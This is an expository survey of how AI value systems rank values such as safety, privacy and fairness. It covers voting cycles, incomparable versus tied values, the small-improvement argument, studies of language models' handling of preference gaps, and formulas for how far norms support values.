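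If the regulator holds two votes in a row and drops the loser of the first, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between safety and privacy, privacy is eliminated and fairness then beats safety. If it is between privacy and fairness, safety wins, and if it is between fairness and safety, privacy wins. Whoever sets the agenda can make any of the three values win by leaving it out of the first vote. Temkin points out that people use the same procedure when they compare cars two at a time and discard the loser, and that the procedure is legitimate only if the comparisons are transitive.

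The group is also vulnerable to the original money pump. If the fees are small, a majority supports replacing S with F, then F with P, then P with S. Each resident votes for two of the three swaps. At the end, the group has S again, and all three residents have shared the fees.

Requiring a majority of more than two-thirds rules out three-value cycles but does not guarantee transitivity. Each person with a linear order can support at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the average support per step cannot exceed two-thirds. Suppose 36 of 100 people have Ana's ranking, 32 have Ben's and 32 have Cleo's. Safety beats privacy by 68 to 32, and privacy beats fairness by the same margin. Transitivity would require safety to rank above fairness, but 64 people prefer fairness to safety.

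Unanimity restores transitivity. Suppose the regulator ranks one value at least as high as another exactly when every resident does. If every resident ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then by transitivity each also ranks x at least as high as z, and so does the regulator. This holds for any number of residents, even if their individual orders contain ties or leave some pairs of values unranked.

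For Ana, Ben and Cleo, however, the unanimous order is empty. On each pair, one person disagrees with the other two, so the order doesn't rank any of safety, privacy and fairness above another, and all six linear orders are compatible with it. If all three residents also put convenience last, they would agree on three of the six pairs among the four values. Larger groups agree on fewer pairs. If each person's linear order is random and independent, three people rank a given pair the same way a quarter of the time, and ten people do so about once in 500.

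## Incomparable values and equally preferred values

A regulator that keeps only the comparisons on which everybody agrees will leave many pairs of values unranked. Unranked pairs resemble ties, since neither value outranks the other, but they follow different rules. A program that treats unranked pairs as ties can therefore produce rankings that nobody gave it.

### Ties carry over, gaps do not

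Two values x and y are tied, written x ~ y, when each is at least as important as the other (x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x). They are incomparable, written x ∥ y, when neither is at least as important as the other. Both relations are symmetric, but only ties are always transitive. If x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ⪰ y ⪰ z gives x ⪰ z, and z ⪰ y ⪰ x gives z ⪰ x, so x ~ z.

Tied values also have the same strict comparisons with other values. Suppose w strictly outranks x, and x ties with y. Then w ⪰ x ⪰ y, so w ⪰ y. If y ⪰ w also held, then x ⪰ y ⪰ w would imply x ⪰ w, which contradicts the assumption that w strictly outranks x. So w strictly outranks y.

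Neither rule holds for incomparable values. The city's order leaves only privacy and fairness unranked. Suppose the city adds a fifth value, data security, which means protecting passengers' records from theft. It ranks data security below safety and above privacy, because a theft of records harms passengers more than the taxi company's own use of them. It leaves data security and fairness unranked. Then privacy ∥ fairness and fairness ∥ data security, yet data security outranks privacy. If privacy and fairness were tied instead, data security would have to outrank fairness too.

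With only the original four values, a tie between privacy and fairness would have fitted every other comparison, since safety outranked both and both outranked convenience. The fifth value, data security, rules this out. If a program recorded fairness as tied with both privacy and data security, those two would also have to tie, which contradicts the city's strict ranking of them. In general, a program can turn every gap in a partial order into a tie and keep every strict comparison only if values that are incomparable with the same third value are never ranked against each other. An order in the 2018 paper by Serramia and colleagues fails this condition because v1 outranks v3 even though the unconnected value v2 is incomparable with both.

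### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the same pattern to argue that for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equally good. Suppose version P of the taxi software serves privacy best and version F serves fairness best, but the city finds neither better overall. The supplier then offers P⁺, which is identical to P except that it deletes trip records an hour sooner. The argument has three premises.

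1. P is neither better nor worse than F.
2. P⁺ is better than P.
3. P⁺ is not better than F.

If P and F were equally good, anything better than P would also be better than F. But P⁺ is better than P (premise 2) and not better than F (premise 3), so P and F are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, by premise 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the two were equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. There are older versions of this argument about preferences, including one that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa.

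The argument compares options, but a value system orders standards. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, stresses that incommensurability holds between options, not between the objectives they serve. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may still clearly prefer one basket of them to another. Nobody can slightly improve privacy itself, so a neighbouring value has to serve as P⁺ in the value order, as data security did.

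The argument also assumes that ties are transitive, but a person's judgments may not follow that rule. If "better" means "tastes better to me", the coffee drinker who likes two extra lumps of sugar but can't taste a single extra lump satisfies all three premises when P is one lump, F is two and P⁺ is three. The cause is a limited palate, not a conflict between values, so the improvement from P to P⁺ should be one that the chooser would notice in any comparison.

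### Ignorance, vagueness, incommensurability and parity

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Even if the city doesn't find either version better, it may not be *true* that neither is better. Such cases have four main explanations.

| Explanation | How P and F relate | What more information would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | one is better or they tie, but the city doesn't know which | reveal the answer |
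| Vagueness | it is indeterminate which of the three relations holds | nothing, though the city could draw a line by decision |
| Incommensurability | neither is better and they do not tie | nothing |
| Parity | neither is better and they do not tie, but a fourth relation holds | nothing |

On the first explanation, a sufficiently well-informed city could rank the two versions. This is plausible for many policy choices, where nobody knows how many passengers a fare check will help, but less plausible when the facts are clear. Wang discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Even if he could predict exactly what each option would achieve, the choice would seem just as hard. Defenders of the first explanation can reply that he still wouldn't know the correct way to weigh the two results. The example therefore shows only that the missing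 knowledge need not be about consequences.

John Broome's explanation is vagueness. Some men are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs doesn't settle whether they are bald. In the same way, P may be a borderline case of "better than F". The first premise is then not true, so the argument fails. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza raises the related objection that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy in words such as "better than".

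Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. His argument uses a long series of versions of P, each slightly more private than the one before, that starts with a version worse than F and ends with one better than F. If there were a zone between them of versions that are neither better than F, worse than F nor equal to it, its upper edge should be blurred, like the edge of baldness. For a version P\* on that edge, it is false that F is better than P\*, and neither true nor false that P\* is better than F. But Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if the first claim is false and the second is not false, then the second is true. P\* would then be better than F, and the edge would be sharp. Since he thinks such edges are never sharp, he concludes that there is no such zone, only a range of borderline cases.

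Broome's argument depends on the collapsing principle, and Carlson and Gustafsson, among others, have published counterexamples to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they weaken his case. They don't affect the simpler argument from economy. Everyone already accepts that comparative words are vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need a further kind of relation.

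Raz accepts that the options in hard cases are incomparable, as they appear to be. He also argues that some relationships depend on refusing a comparison. People who are offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month are typically indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because being a companion involves judging that companionship and money are incommensurable. He does not claim that companionship is worth more, because people who took the money would then be acting against reason. Ruth Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Her objection seems less serious for the value order of a particular society, which may well depend on its conventions.

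In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) challenges an assumption shared by the other three explanations, that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equal. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her main example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. To argue that they are still comparable, Chang considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. According to Chang, a small difference in a single respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

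Like the spectrum arguments against transitivity, this argument relies on many small steps. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that it exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with", as does the argument that removing single grains never destroys a heap. Chang anticipates this objection and accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness. She maintains, however, that a decree can settle a borderline case of baldness and leave nothing to discuss, while in a hard comparison it remains an open question how the two things relate. This reply is persuasive for Mozart and Michelangelo, but less so for a city that would be content to let a committee vote settle the order of privacy and fairness.

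A preorder represents all four of these explanations the same way, by leaving the pair unranked. Chang therefore argues that partial orders don't fully describe the attitudes a rational agent can have.

Serramia and colleagues describe incomparable values as those for which the regulation authority *cannot assess* which one it prefers or whether they tie. This wording suggests that the authority does prefer one or rank them equally, but doesn't know which. Their formal definition allows for any cause, since it only requires that the graph have no path between the values. The cause matters later in their method, which assigns random utilities to unranked values and so places one above the other. That order may be right if the authority merely doesn't know its preference, but it can't be right if the values are incommensurable or on a par.

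Disagreement between people can also leave values incomparable, and none of the four explanations covers it. The authority writes on behalf of a society, whose members may rank values differently. Ana, Ben and Cleo's unanimous order was empty because there was no pair that all three ranked the same way, although none of them was ignorant, vague or torn.

### Gaps that await an answer and gaps that are final

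Whether to try to close a gap often matters more to a designer than what caused it. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, where more information or thought may still make it possible to rank a pair, from assertive incompleteness, where someone claims that the pair cannot be ranked. Gaps caused by ignorance are usually tentative, though some may never close because nobody can get the information. The gap between companionship and money in Raz's example is assertive.

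If both gaps in the city's five-value order are tentative, fairness will eventually take one of five positions: above data security, tied with it, between data security and privacy, tied with privacy, or below privacy. Each position gives a different weak order, and one answer may be enough to choose among them. If the city decides that fairness outranks data security, transitivity places it above privacy as well, but if the city decides only that fairness outranks privacy, the gap between fairness and data security remains. A program that treats the gaps as tentative should therefore keep asking and update the rest of the order after each answer.

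If the gaps are final, such repeated questioning does damage. A regulator who has to answer the same question every month will eventually name one of the values, if only to end the questions, and the program will store the answer as a ranking. The obvious remedy is to label each unranked pair to show whether the regulator considers the question open. None of the definitions of a value system described so far includes such a label. Bench-Capon and colleagues come closest, since they expect an audience's ranking to emerge during the debate, which makes its early gaps tentative.

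### What choices reveal

Software often has to infer preferences from choices, but a forced choice between two options doesn't show whether the agent considers them equally good (a tie) or has no ranking of them (a gap). Suppose the city must choose between P and F, and it names P. It may prefer P, or it may have a tie or a gap. Repeating the question only helps show whether it has a preference. If it names each version half the time, it probably doesn't prefer either, but it could still have a tie or a gap.

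Danan argues in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that if preferences are complete, observers can infer that someone weakly prefers the option they choose from a pair. Without completeness this inference fails, because an undecided person also chooses something. Wang points out that the same ambiguity affects the human choices that developers use to train AI systems. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over.

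A third option can help distinguish two options that an agent values equally from two that it cannot compare. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) reject economists' common belief that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. They show that an observer may be able to tell an indifferent agent from an indecisive one. The table shows how this works for a city that accepts any option unless it prefers another one on the menu.

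| Menu | Accepted if P and F tie | Accepted if P and F are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| P, F | P or F | P or F |
| P, P⁺ | P⁺ | P⁺ |
| P⁺, F | P⁺ | P⁺ or F |
| P, F, P⁺ | P⁺ | P⁺ or F |

The first two rows are the same in both columns. The third row is the small-improvement test written as a choice. The fourth conflicts with a standard principle of economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a chooser who accepts P from a menu that also offers F may not accept F and reject P from another menu that offers both. The city with the gap does this because P⁺ displaces P but not F. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one and build a theory of choice on it.

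The method works only if the observer learns every option that the chooser would accept, or repeats each menu often enough to find out. It also requires a third option that relates differently to the other two. The original four-value order has no such option for privacy and fairness, because safety relates to both in the same way and so does convenience. Choices involving those values therefore can't reveal whether privacy and fairness are incomparable or equally preferred. Another limit is that the coffee drinker's choices would match the right-hand column.

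Wang argues more generally that choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This seems too strong for equality, because the table gives a usable test for a chooser who has stable preferences and can tell similar options apart. The claim does seem right for uncertainty, since a city that wrongly believes P⁺ and F are equally good and a city that doesn't know which is better could both accept either one.

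Experimenters can better distinguish equal preference from incomparability by letting people postpone the decision. Someone who considers two options equally good has no reason to pay for a delay, while someone who can't compare them might. In Gerasimou's *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), subjects made 50 decisions and could select several options at once. One group had to choose, while the other could also avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. Utility maximisation or one of two models of incomplete preferences explained the choices of only about 55 per cent of the subjects well.

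*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares forced with unforced choices. Some subjects departed from utility maximisation only by deferring, and were consistent whenever they chose. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of this behaviour better than ordinary rational choice did. In that model, people choose when one option beats all the others and otherwise defer. Deferral doesn't always mean that the options are incomparable, because people also put off choosing when every option is bad.

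### Gaps in the answers of language models

Researchers studying artificial agents have only recently begun to consider these distinctions. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests whether four models released in 2025 can recognise gaps in someone else's written preferences. Each model received each type of question 30 times. Some questions had answers that followed from the stated preferences, and others did not. To decide whether a is preferred to b in a partial order, a model has to look for a chain of stated comparisons from one to the other. If there is no chain in either direction, the correct answer is that the pair is unranked.

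Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to rank pairs that the order left unranked, or to report that the input was faulty. One shortcut they used was to count how many items each candidate directly outranks. In the city's five-value order, if the city listed every comparison, this would put data security above fairness, since data security outranks two values and fairness only one. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made the opposite error, stopping the search too early and reporting pairs as unranked when a chain of comparisons ranked them. Their good scores on unranked pairs are therefore weak evidence that they understood the order.

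The models' errors were more uniform with bundles of items. When the ranking of single items did not determine which bundle was better, all four models almost always compared only the best item in each, even when one bundle had a single item and the other had 20. This rule would decide whether safety alone outranks privacy and fairness together, even though the city had not said. Letting the models write code made no difference, because they built the rule into the program, and every answer was wrong. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice answer helped Gemini recognise gaps in partial orders, but led Claude to choose it when the order did determine the answer.

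These tests concern other people's preferences. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, come closer to testing the models' own. They presented nine models with pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In one experiment, the models could also choose to flip a coin. Human respondents used the coin in most scenarios, while the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though much less than people did.

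Other answers then replaced the coin: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the two are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The models still seldom chose them. The last two answers correspond roughly to a near-tie and to ignorance, but none of the four corresponds to incommensurability. Choosing the coin is ambiguous too, since someone who thinks the patients have equal claims could sensibly choose it. Avoiding the coin also doesn't show that a model has a complete ranking, because the model may just have a strong tendency to give a definite answer.

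Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, with the coin as an option. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66 per cent of held-out decisions, up from 45 per cent. The models had never flipped the coin before training. Afterwards they flipped it often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

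Other studies exclude gaps by design. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has a model choose between two items under random letter labels, repeats the question in both orders and with several wordings, and counts the wins. This guards against a bias towards the first item or a particular letter, but the procedure discards any answer that matches neither label. A model that always replied "I can't rank these" would have no wins, and one that replied this way half the time would look the same as one that always chose.

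None of these studies applies the small-improvement test to a model's own choices, and Wang writes that no study has shown a language model identifying options as incommensurable. The kidney experiment could include the test with only one more step. When a model flips the coin between two patients, the researcher could make one of them slightly healthier and ask again. If the model now chooses the healthier patient, it had treated the two as tied. If it still flips the coin, it either treats the patients as incomparable or considers the improvement negligible. The researcher could check for the second possibility by asking the model to choose between the improved patient and the same patient without the improvement.

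Wang suggests building an agent that would pass the test. It would contain several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently, and would prefer one option to another only if every model scored it higher. Suppose P scores 10 for privacy and 6 for fairness, and F scores the reverse. One model weights privacy at 0.55 and fairness at 0.45, and the other swaps the weights. The first scores P higher, by 8.2 to 7.8, and the second scores F higher by the same margin, so the agent has no preference. If P's privacy score rises to 10.2, the second model still scores F higher, by 8.2 to 7.89, and the agent still has no preference. If it rises to 11, both models score P higher and the agent prefers P.

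Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it. In this two-model version, the agent would consider two options equal only if their scores matched on both objectives, so it would hardly ever report a tie. The size of its gaps would also depend entirely on the range of weights. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, even the improvement to 10.2 would make P the unanimous choice.

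## Measuring how far a norm or an action supports a value

Before Wang's agent can compare two versions of the taxi software, somebody has to score each version for privacy and for fairness. A regulator choosing between norms also has to score them, because the value order doesn't include how far each norm supports a value. Researchers have proposed several measures, which differ mainly in how much the designer has to supply.

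### Yes or no

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues require only a list of the values that each norm promotes, with at least one value per norm. A norm promotes a value if its goal is in line with that value, so the designer judges the norm by its purpose rather than its effects. For example, a duty to fill in a customs form promotes safety if that is its goal, even if the forms have no effect on safety.

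In 2020, Serramia and colleagues dropped the numerical rates of their 2018 method and returned to such lists, warning that turning qualitative information into numbers can introduce errors and biases. They also added two consistency conditions.

- A norm that generalises another promotes every value that the narrower norm promotes. If a customs form for foreigners promotes safety, so does a customs form for everyone.
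- Two exclusive norms never promote the same value. At the border, unconditional crossing promotes free movement, and the checks that it rules out all promote safety.

The condition on general norms fits the border example but can fail in other cases. For example, a duty to offer half-price taxi rides to poor passengers plausibly promotes fairness, but extending this duty to all passengers also helps the rich and may not promote fairness at all.

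The lists also leave out demotion, which the 2020 paper defers to later work. For example, they record that a rule letting agents throw garbage out of their way promotes timeliness, but not that it demotes civility.

### A rate from −1 to 1

The 2018 method of Serramia and colleagues can record that a norm demotes a value. The designer gives each norm a support rate for every value. The rate is 1 if the norm totally promotes the value, −1 if it totally demotes it, and 0 if the two are unrelated. For example, a convention of wearing dark clothes at funerals promotes respect, so its rate for respect is positive.

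The paper doesn't explain how to decide between a rate of 0.3 and one of 0.6, and its experiments with values set every rate to 1. The number of rates also grows quickly. The largest tests had 5,000 norms and about 150 values, so a full table of rates would have some 750,000 entries.

Allowing negative rates can change which norms are best, as the paper's border example shows. In this version, free crossing is compatible with a rule that only locals must fill in a form. Free crossing has a rate of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and the form rule has the opposite rates, so their rates add up to 0 on both values. Because the society prefers free movement to safety, free crossing alone is better than the two norms combined. Yet the paper reports that free crossing *with* the form rule is optimal. The 2017 paper gave the same answer, which was correct there because norms could not demote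 values.

### Deriving a norm's support from the action it regulates

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) calculates support rates from judgments about actions. For each value, the designer rates how praiseworthy it is to perform each action a, written α⁺(a), and to skip it, written α⁻(a), on a scale from −1 to 1. The two ratings must not have the same sign, because performing and skipping an action can't both be good, or both bad, by a single standard.

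The rate then depends on these judgments and on what the norm does with the action:

- an obligation has the rate (α⁺ − α⁻)/2;
- a permission has ε times that rate, where the designer picks a number ε between 0 and 1;
- a prohibition has the rate (α⁻ − α⁺)/2, the opposite of the obligation.

The paper applies the formulas to the agent that finds garbage in its path. The table uses its judgments, with ε set to 1.

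| Norm | Civility: perform, skip | Rate for civility | Timeliness: perform, skip | Rate for timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| must clean up garbage in the way | 0.8, 0 | 0.4 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 |
| must clean up all garbage in sight | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −1, 1 | −1 |
| may kick garbage aside | −1, 1 | −1 | 1, −1 | 1 |

Cleaning up all the garbage in sight is as civil as an action can be, but obliging agents to do it has a rate of only 0.5 because the garbage isn't theirs, so skipping it is neutral. An obligation reaches a rate of 1 only when the action is entirely good to perform and entirely bad to skip.

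The formula is one of many that satisfy the paper's requirements. For instance, if performing an action is praiseworthy, obliging or permitting it must not demote the value, and forbidding it must not promote the value. These requirements rule out easy mistakes in setting rates by hand, such as giving positive rates to both a duty to perform an action and a ban on it.

The number ε is harder to justify. According to the paper, a low ε favours obligations over permissions. This holds for permissions that promote a value, but a low ε also shrinks the harm attributed to permissions that work against one. At ε = 0.1, permission to kick garbage aside counts only 0.1 against civility, although kicking it gets the lowest score on the scale.

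Judgments can also come from surveys. The 2023 paper uses answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic in the 2017 European Values Study. The values are religion and permissiveness, and the actions are adoption by homosexual couples and divorce. The paper takes the judgments for religion from people who consider religion important, and those for permissiveness from everyone else. Since it assumes that skipping an action is exactly as bad as performing it is good, the rate of a permission at ε = 1 equals the judgment. In Sweden, permission to adopt has a rate of 0.31 for religion and 0.69 for permissiveness. The method recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and forbidding both in Albania.

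These rates measure whether religious people approve of an action, not whether the action serves religion. A religious Swede may approve of adoption for reasons unrelated to faith. Religious Swedes judged the two actions more favourably than non-religious Albanians did. The paper concludes that societies interpret the same value differently, but the answers may simply reflect national attitudes to adoption and divorce.

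### Judging a norm by the states it leads to

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, start from outcomes instead. Their model consists of states and actions that lead from one state to another. For each agent and value, a number Prf(s, s′) between −1 and 1 measures how much the agent prefers the new state s′ to the old state s with respect to that value. A norm changes which states actions lead to. Under a 20 per cent income tax, for example, paying a worker leads to a state in which the worker is richer by 80 per cent of the salary instead of all of it.

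A path is a sequence of such transitions. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over every transition in every path that is possible under the norm:

alignment = (sum of Prf over all transitions in all paths) ÷ (total number of transitions)

A positive result means the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative result means it is misaligned. When there are too many paths to list, a program can sample some at random.

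The paper illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. They gain 6 points each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gains nothing. Three norms are available: no tax, a fixed tax of one third of every gain, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. The value is equality. On its strictest reading, inequality is the gap between the players' totals divided by the larger total, and Prf is the inequality before the round minus the inequality after it.

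Suppose both players have 6 points and play one more round, with all four combinations of moves equally likely. Each cell shows the new totals and the resulting Prf.

| Moves | No tax | Fixed tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 12 and 12: 0 | 10 and 10: 0 | 9 and 9: 0 |
| only one defects (two ways) | 6 and 15: −0.6 | 6 and 12: −0.5 | 6 and 10: −0.4 |
| both defect | 9 and 9: 0 | 8 and 8: 0 | 9 and 9: 0 |
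| Alignment | −0.3 | −0.25 | −0.2 |

The incremental tax has the highest alignment, but that alignment is still negative because players who start out equal can only stay equal or become less equal. The paper's *relative* alignment, which subtracts one norm's alignment from another's, is more informative here than the sign alone, which would suggest that a redistributive tax opposes equality. The incremental tax's alignment is 0.1 higher than that of no tax.

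The starting point can also change the ranking. If the players start with 6 and 12 points, all three norms have positive alignment, at about 0.09 for no tax, 0.10 for the incremental tax and 0.13 for the fixed tax. The fixed tax now ranks highest, mainly because the players end up equal if only the poorer one defects. How far a norm supports equality therefore depends partly on how equal the society already is.

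Alignment also depends on the length of the paths. On the strict reading of equality, the changes along a path add up to the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end, because the intermediate values cancel. A ten-round path from total inequality to total equality therefore averages only 0.1 per round. This is the best possible alignment over ten rounds, whereas a support rate of 0.1 in the 2018 sense means that the norm hardly matters.

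Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds for each combination of norm, reading of equality and permitted moves. On the strict reading, the incremental tax did best whenever one player always made the same move, and the fixed tax tied with no tax. If the players start with nothing, this tie is expected, because a tax of one third shrinks both totals in the same proportion. The researchers also tested three looser readings of equality. The loosest counts only the agent's own gain, and under it no tax ranks first and the incremental tax last when the agent always cooperates. Two people who both say they value equality could therefore need opposite norms. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d’Inverno (2024) later argued that the field still lacked a foundational computational model of values and proposed one based on social psychology.

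*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the measure for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. Its main change is to average scores within each path and then across paths, whereas Sierra and colleagues pool all the transitions, which gives long paths more weight. If a norm allows a one-step path that scores −1 and a three-step path that scores 0 at every step, the norm's alignment is −0.25 if transitions are pooled and −0.5 if they are averaged path by path.

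Barez and Torr give the example of a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A norm of always driving slowly has an alignment of 0 with safety, because the car stays in the safe state. A norm of driving fast when safe has an alignment of about −0.22, since the preference drops by 0.2 from safe to unsafe and by 0.4 from unsafe to accident. The ranking is sensible, but the calculation is hard to check because they mention four paths without listing them and give transition probabilities that the formula doesn't use. In one passage they also interpret positive numbers as a preference for the *earlier* state, which would reverse the signs in the example. They acknowledge that the measure has not been tested empirically.

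The 0 for slow driving is an example of a wider problem with measuring change. A norm that preserves perfect safety has the same alignment as a norm about the colour of the car, because neither changes how safe the car is. Relative alignment again helps, as long as the alternative is a norm under which the car would become less safe.

State-based measures can handle norms that work only in combination. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra design whole sets of norms automatically and use the Shapley value from game theory to analyse individual norms. A norm's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to alignment across all possible orders of introducing the norms. Suppose a duty for pedestrians to use marked crossings and a duty for taxis to stop at them each raise alignment with safety by 0.1 alone, but by 0.5 together. Whichever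 comes first adds 0.1 and the other adds 0.4, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. Fixed support rates of 0.1 each would give the pair a total of only 0.2.

### Two speed limits

Suppose the city is considering a limit of either 30 or 50 km/h for a road that currently has none. The two norms are exclusive because the road can have only one limit, but both promote safety. The 2020 conditions don't allow exclusive norms to promote the same value. The designer could instead record the limits as substitutable, because substitutable norms may promote the same value and a sound norm system still can't contain both. But a list that records only whether each norm promotes safety would still not show that the lower limit is safer.

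The 2020 condition makes sense when two norms conflict over a single action. Under the 2023 formula, prohibiting an action never promotes a value that obliging or permitting the same action promotes. The speed limits are a different case because they forbid two different actions, driving above 30 and driving above 50.

The 2023 formula scores a prohibition by how bad the forbidden action is, so it can score a stricter speed limit below a looser one. A typical case of driving above 50 is worse than a typical case of driving above 30, which includes driving at 31. Suppose the designer judges driving above 50 at −0.9 for safety and not doing so at 0.9, and judges driving above 30 at −0.5 and not doing so at 0.5. The 50 limit then has a rate of 0.9 for safety and the 30 limit only 0.5, even though the 30 limit forbids everything the 50 limit forbids and more.

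The ranking is correct if the judgments cover all the occasions on which people would perform the action, rather than a typical occasion. The garbage example seems to use this interpretation, since its judgments are more extreme for cleaning up all visible garbage than for cleaning up only what is in the way. The definition doesn't specify which interpretation to use, so two careful designers could rank the limits in opposite ways.

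A state-based measure requires the designer to model how drivers respond to each speed limit and how often they crash, but not to judge speeding in the abstract. If most drivers ignored the 30 limit and obeyed the 50 limit, the higher limit could be safer.

### One value, two groups

A norm can promote a value for some people and demote it for others. Suppose a city requires taxis to keep to main roads after dark. Passengers become safer, but pedestrians on the main roads become slightly less safe. A designer using lists has to choose between "promotes safety" and "doesn't promote safety". A support rate can at best be a compromise between the two effects. If they balance, the rate is 0, which by definition means that the norm is unrelated to safety.

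One remedy is to split safety into passenger safety and pedestrian safety, each with its own rate. But the city then has to place both in its value order, which it may be reluctant to do.

Sierra and colleagues attach each preference to an agent, so a rule can have different alignments for passengers and pedestrians. If its alignment is 0.6 for each of 10 passengers and −0.1 for each of 90 pedestrians, the average is −0.03. The lowest individual alignment is −0.1, and the average for passengers alone is 0.6. The paper allows any method of combining the agents' alignments and uses the average only as an example, so the choice of method is explicit.

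This works only if each agent judges states by its own safety. In the model, the agent holds the preference but does not necessarily bear the effect. A passenger who cares about pedestrians might give the rule a negative alignment, and then we could no longer tell from the numbers which group the rule endangers.

### Whether 0.5 for safety equals 0.5 for privacy

The definition of a support rate gives meaning only to −1, 0 and 1. A designer who rates one norm at 0.8 for safety and two others at 0.5 may mean only that all three promote safety and that the first promotes it most. Cubing the rates preserves this meaning, because it keeps their order and leaves −1, 0 and 1 unchanged. But the two weaker norms' rates add up to 1.0 before cubing, which is more than the first norm's 0.8, and to 0.25 after cubing, which is less than its 0.512. Comparing sums of support rates can therefore give results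 that depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, as it can with ordinal utilities.

Rates can be added only if they are on a scale where 0.5 is half of 1. The designer can create such a scale by tying the rate to something countable, such as the share of injuries that a norm prevents. A norm with a rate of 0.5 then prevents half the injuries. Two such norms together may still not prevent all injuries, because they may prevent some of the same ones.

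A well-defined scale for each value does not make the values comparable. A rate of 0.5 for safety means halfway from no effect to total promotion of safety, and 0.5 for privacy means halfway from no effect to total promotion of privacy, but the definitions do not make these two distances equal.

The choice of endpoint alone can reverse a decision. Suppose taxis injure 20 people a year and all traffic injures 100, and a new rule would prevent 10 of the taxi injuries. If total promotion of safety means no taxi injuries, the rule has a rate of 0.5. If it means no traffic injuries, the rate is 0.1. A rival rule has a rate of 0.3 for privacy. Suppose a method multiplies each rate by the value's utility, say 2 for safety and 1 for privacy. The safety rule then wins by 1.0 to 0.3 with the first endpoint and loses by 0.2 to 0.3 with the second.

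Making safety's utility five times as large would correct for the wider endpoint, but a utility computed only from the value order can't include this factor, because the order contains no information about endpoints.

Yes-or-no lists have the same problem if a method adds them up. The 2017 method does this, which in effect treats every case of promotion as equally large. Sierra and colleagues explicitly assume that judging values by consequences eventually commits one to treating them as commensurable, though not to any particular way of combining them. Anyone who leaves privacy and fairness unranked because they consider them incommensurable should therefore not average the alignments with those two values.

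Some comparisons need no common scale. If one norm has rates of 0.5 for privacy and 0.4 for fairness, and another has 0.3 and 0.2, the first is better on both, whatever the endpoints of the two scales. For other comparisons, the designer needs an exchange rate between the values. If the city would give up at most 0.2 in privacy to gain 0.1 in safety, a unit of safety is worth two units of privacy, at least for changes of about that size. Researchers can also estimate exchange rates from people's choices between options. The city may have no exchange rate between privacy and fairness.

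## Computing a preference utility for each value

Many regulators can rank their values but can't say how much more one matters than another. A method that multiplies each support rate by a utility needs a number for every value, so researchers have computed these numbers, called preference utilities, from the value order alone. In the two main formulas, each value's utility depends recursively on the utilities of the values below it.

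### The two formulas

In 2017, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues started from a linear order and used this rule:

u(v) = 1 + the sum of the utilities of *all* values less preferred than v

Suppose the city has ranked privacy above fairness, so that its four values form a chain: safety, privacy, fairness, convenience. Convenience has nothing below it and gets 1. Fairness gets 1 + 1 = 2, privacy gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and safety gets 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8. Each value added at the top of the chain gets twice the previous highest utility. With 150 values, the top utility would be about 7 × 10⁴⁴. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so the utilities of the lowest values would be lost to rounding when added to the top one.

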